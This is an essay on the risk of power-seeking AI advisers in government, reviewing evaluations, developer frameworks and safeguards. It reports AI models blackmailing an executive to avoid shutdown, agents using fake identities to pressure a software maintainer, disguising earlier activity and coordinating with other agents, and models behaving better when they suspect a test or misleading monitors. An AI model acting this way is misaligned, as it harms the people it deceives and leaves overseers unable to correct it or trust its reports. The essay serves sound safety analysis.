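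Developers usually know little about where their systems are used. For example, they can't tell whether a customer's purchasing manager can sign a $5 million contract alone or needs two colleagues to agree. The customer has to judge how the setting affects the risk, and a small agency may have nobody who knows how to do that.

### Threats in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known test of whether models try to coerce people. It tested 16 leading models with access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

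The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary work. But the models found leverage over a decision maker in office emails and used it without anyone suggesting blackmail.

Anthropic later reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the Claude models that followed it never blackmailed anyone in this test. Better training may explain the change. The scenario was also well known by then, so the newer models' training data probably included descriptions of it, and the models might have recognised the test.

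Text about AI in a model's training data can affect how the model answers such tests. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two actions, one of which would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or otherwise pursue goals of its own. A model trained on ordinary web text chose that action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the text consisted of extra documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions that the extra documents had not been written to match, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

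That is encouraging for developers, but it makes a good score on this kind of test less reassuring. Each question lists the ethical action next to the unethical one. An AI adviser deciding what to leave out of a minister's briefing gets no such reminder, and nobody has told it that the choice matters.

### A software maintainer who refused

The AISI test in which a model tried to get harmful code into an open-source project is stronger evidence, because the person it tried to influence was real. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran one cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)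 reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five. The tenth was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer still refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

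One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. This is a crude form of the alliance-building that worries Kokotajlo, though the allies were other AI agents. Because this agent influenced later ones, the runs were not fully independent, and "one in five" is a poor guide to how often another test would produce the same behaviour.

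AISI thinks the agents did all this to finish the task. An error in the instructions led some of them to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but others broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had told them not to manipulate people, because AISI had not thought such an instruction necessary. Their behavior supports the more modest form of instrumental convergence, in which a system seeks whatever help its current task seems to require. None of it suggests that Mythos 5 wanted influence for later use.

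OpenAI told the *Guardian* that the test took place in "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026). That is a fair objection to using the results as a forecast. But the conditions were unusual mainly in what they allowed the agents to do, and nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone.

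A more difficult objection is that Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the challenge as a simulation to find out. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model believes it is in a simulation. They are right, because a system that decides on weak grounds that its targets are simulated will sometimes harm real people.

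Developers can also search their records for misconduct instead of staging it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all already known to the company, and nothing else as serious. But the software searched for signs of internet access, and an adviser that slowly talked its user into giving it a bigger role would have left none.

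### When a model suspects a test

A system seeking influence would have good reason to behave well during evaluations. In the 2025 blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 55% of runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it said it was probably being tested.

Recent models more often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit examined the model's internal workings to try to measure how often it acted on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found test awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

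When a model often suspects it is being tested, a low overall rate of misbehavior can hide a much higher rate in the runs where it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, and only when it doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 1.8% of the others. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 25% of the others.

cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness affected the model's choices but said little about whether it made them better or worse, or by how much. A small outside experiment offers a partial answer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated 34%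 of the time without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

peralice calls these results very tentative, and cheating on a programming task is not the same as manipulating an official. But the method is cheap and would work for tests of influence as well. Evaluators could run each scenario with and without such a line and publish the gap. A model with a low rate of misconduct and a small gap would deserve more trust than one with the same low rate and a large gap.

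Without such measurements, people can draw different conclusions from the same improvement. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the July test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains this.

A model that always suspected it was being tested, even in its real work, might always behave well. This safety would be fragile because the suspicion would be weakest when the model had the most influence. A system that advised a ministry for three years, for example, would see its advice turn into roads and budgets, and would have less and less reason to think the situation was staged.

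Monitoring real use avoids part of this problem. Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, but AISI finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier AISI paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations might become harder. A model's bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. If the model writes that the person it is deceiving is simulated, a monitor that accepts this will let the deception through.

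### What companies and the European Union have promised to do

Even a good test is useful only if somebody acts on the result. Three leading developers have published their own rules for acting on test results, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act.

| Document | What it assesses | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
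| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Whether a model could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe harm; separately, whether it could undermine human control | The model reaches a set level of ability, and the company must then judge whether its safeguards are adequate |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion | A "high" level of ability in one of these areas, which requires safeguards before release |
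| Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026) | How likely a misaligned model is to cause a catastrophe, by several pathways | The company's overall judgement of the risk |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Harmful manipulation and loss of control, among other risks | Risk above a level that each company defines for itself |

OpenAI's first risk framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a category and reserved the highest rating for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company dropped the category in 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. The usage rules apply to customers, so they would do little about a model that lobbied its user on its own behalf.

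Google DeepMind added its first threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but it treats manipulation mainly as something people might misuse a model to do. It assesses misaligned systems separately, by asking whether a model reasons well enough about its situation to evade oversight. A misaligned AI adviser that manipulated a minister would fall partly under each category. It might be quite persuasive and fairly good at avoiding notice, yet stay below both thresholds.

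Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. It then rates each pathway to harm separately. The company's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 had included the sabotage of decisions inside major governments as one such pathway.

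The August report rates catastrophic harm as less likely from customers' use of the models than from use inside Anthropic. That is reasonable for sabotage of AI research, since a model could do the most damage on the company's own computers. It is less obviously true for influence over governments, which are customers. Anthropic also sees less of what happens after a customer takes a model's advice. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which might catch mistakes but also gives the system some influence over its own rating.

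Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 as low in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but writes that such ratings are "ultimately a function of vibes". In his view, the company collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement call. On biological risk, he wants Anthropic to say what score would have led to a higher rating. The same question applies to influence, though it is harder to say what a score for influence would measure.

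The EU code has the most relevant wording. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort the behaviour of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, and its definition of loss of control mentions power-seeking. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies that sign the code could get the same test results and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model.

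None of the four documents sets a threshold for bargaining. The freight company's system described at the beginning would pass under all of them, because it asked honestly for more computing power and fewer required signatures, manipulated nobody, and left its managers able to switch it off. The frameworks might catch a system that made threats, but probably not one that offered a faction good terms.

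A test for this would be fairly easy to design. Evaluators could have a system negotiate for its owner and offer it a choice between two contracts. One earns the owner $100,000, and the other earns the owner $95,000 but gives the system permanent access to a supplier's database, which it doesn't need for its task. A system that takes the second contract has given up $5,000 of its owner's earnings for power. By varying the gap between the two payments, evaluators could measure how much a system would give up for the access, and whether that amount rises from one model to the next. They would still need a version of the test in which the system had little reason to suspect it was being tested.

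### When people use AI to seize power

Forethought's report on coups considers how the people in charge of an AI system might use it to take over a country, a danger these frameworks mostly leave out. They could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, and build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. They could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and develop weapons.

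In a post introducing the report, Forethought's researchers write that a coup using AI differs little from takeover by a misaligned AI. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, either for itself in a takeover or for the small group that controls it in a coup. They consider coups a comparable risk that gets much less attention.

Some safeguards would help both against AI systems that seek power for themselves and against people who use AI to seize power. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive secretly tells the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and each generation then passes the loyalty on. An auditor checking for that loyalty would look for much the same sign as one checking for a hidden misaligned goal, which is behaviour that changes once the system has a chance to act. Other safeguards could reduce one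 risk while increasing the other. Training a system to obey its developer without question makes it less likely to seek power for itself, but more useful to a developer who wants to seize power.

A small group might not need a coup to take power. Qureshi reports that Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, thinks elections could continue but stop mattering, because checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes eight months to hear a case can't restrain a government whose AI workforce drafts and carries out a new policy every day. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that courts and legislatures could keep up. But if the branches used the same model and it was misaligned, it would be working inside all of them.

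### Adding up the routes

One way to rate a danger that has never happened is to list the ways it could happen, estimate the probability of each and add them up. In November 2026, nonplus, in work for Forethought, used this method to reach the 23% estimate mentioned earlier for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The two largest routes are the alliance between an elected leader and an AI company, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

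The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them want. Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives, and a 60% chance that people solve alignment if it does. Both conditions then hold 48% of the time, so the overall chance of such a small group taking control in that way is about 11%. In another 32% of cases, superintelligence arrives but nobody can rely on it to do what they want. A misaligned adviser might rule in those cases, which the 23% does not cover.

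Small changes to the inputs can change such totals a lot. If a route has four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. At 70% per step the chance is 24%, and few people could say confidently whether a political step deserves 50% or 70%. Adding routes together can also give an impossible total. Six routes that each look 20% likely on their own would add up to 120%, because the estimates ignore that only one group can end up in control.

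*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the sources of an actor's advantage rather than from who ends up in charge. It notes, for example, that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. People can check these figures every year, unlike the probability of a coup. But the figures don't show whether anyone would use the advantage to seize power.

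Estimates by route are most useful for finding out where people disagree. The low figure of 8% that nonplus gives for routes through company leaders relies on governments stopping those leaders, whereas Cotra is more worried that a leading company could gain unprecedented power. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of getting far enough ahead, and its leader then has a 50% chance of trying to take over. If the government has a 20% chance of failing to stop the attempt, the route has a 4% chance of success. If the government has a 60% chance of failing, the route has a 12% chance. Two people who disagreed only about the government's chance of failure could study what a government could do in the first few weeks instead of arguing about companies.

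The same method could be used for misaligned advisers, but it would have the same weaknesses, so its estimate of the total risk would deserve little trust. However, halving the probability of any one step in a route halves the risk from that route, so a government doesn't need the total to decide which step would be cheapest to guard.

### Watching the advice and the dependence

The setting is probably the easiest thing to control when guarding against power-seeking by AI advisers in government. An official can change what a model has access to and who checks its work, even though she can't retrain it or know whether it is disposed to seek power.

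Mohseni's proposal to track dependence on AI would help here if the measure led to a decision. A ministry could switch off its AI adviser for one unannounced working day each quarter and record which services stopped. Even if nothing got done on those four days, the ministry would lose less than 2% of the year's work. A rule could then forbid the ministry to give the system new permissions until the ministry had fixed whatever failed.

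A one-day drill would miss slower losses, because staff can get through a day on the previous day's plans. The traffic ministry in the earlier story might have passed every such drill and still needed two years to train human controllers. An accurate assessment would therefore include an estimate of how long it would take to restore normal service without the system, occasionally checked by a drill lasting several weeks. Managers would resist this, with some justification, because the longer drills would harm people who use the service.

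Governments could also record what AI systems advise officials to do. The recording would have to be automatic, since only 15% of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. The record should include the options the system left out or argued against, and whether the advice would have increased the system's own access, budget or importance.

An auditor could then compare the adviser with a model from another developer. Suppose 60 decisions in a year affect the adviser's own role. The adviser recommends expanding that role in 45 of them, and the other model, given the same files, does so in 33. If the two models had the same tendency, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 50. But if the adviser recommended expansion in 60% of cases and the other model in 55%, the auditor would need roughly 1,500 recommendations from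 each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One ministry would take 25 years to produce that many, so governments would have to pool their records to detect a bias that small.

A gap wouldn't prove that the adviser was seeking power, because the adviser might have better information about its own usefulness than the other model. The comparison is good at detecting one unusual system, but it would show no gap if both models had learned the same bias from similar training.

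Officials would also object, because a complete record of a minister's conversations with her AI adviser would be valuable to a foreign spy or a political opponent. Some ministers would respond by using an AI system on a private phone. The official record would then show no sign of a problem, even though the public would be less safe than before. Keeping the record sealed and letting an independent auditor see only the decisions that affect the system's own role would reduce both problems.

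Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would make the comparison easy, because officials would already have a second model. It would also weaken any one system's bargaining position, since officials could give its work to another. A government that waits until it depends on a single provider will find the change much more expensive, and it may be relying on the system it is thinking of replacing for advice about the cost.
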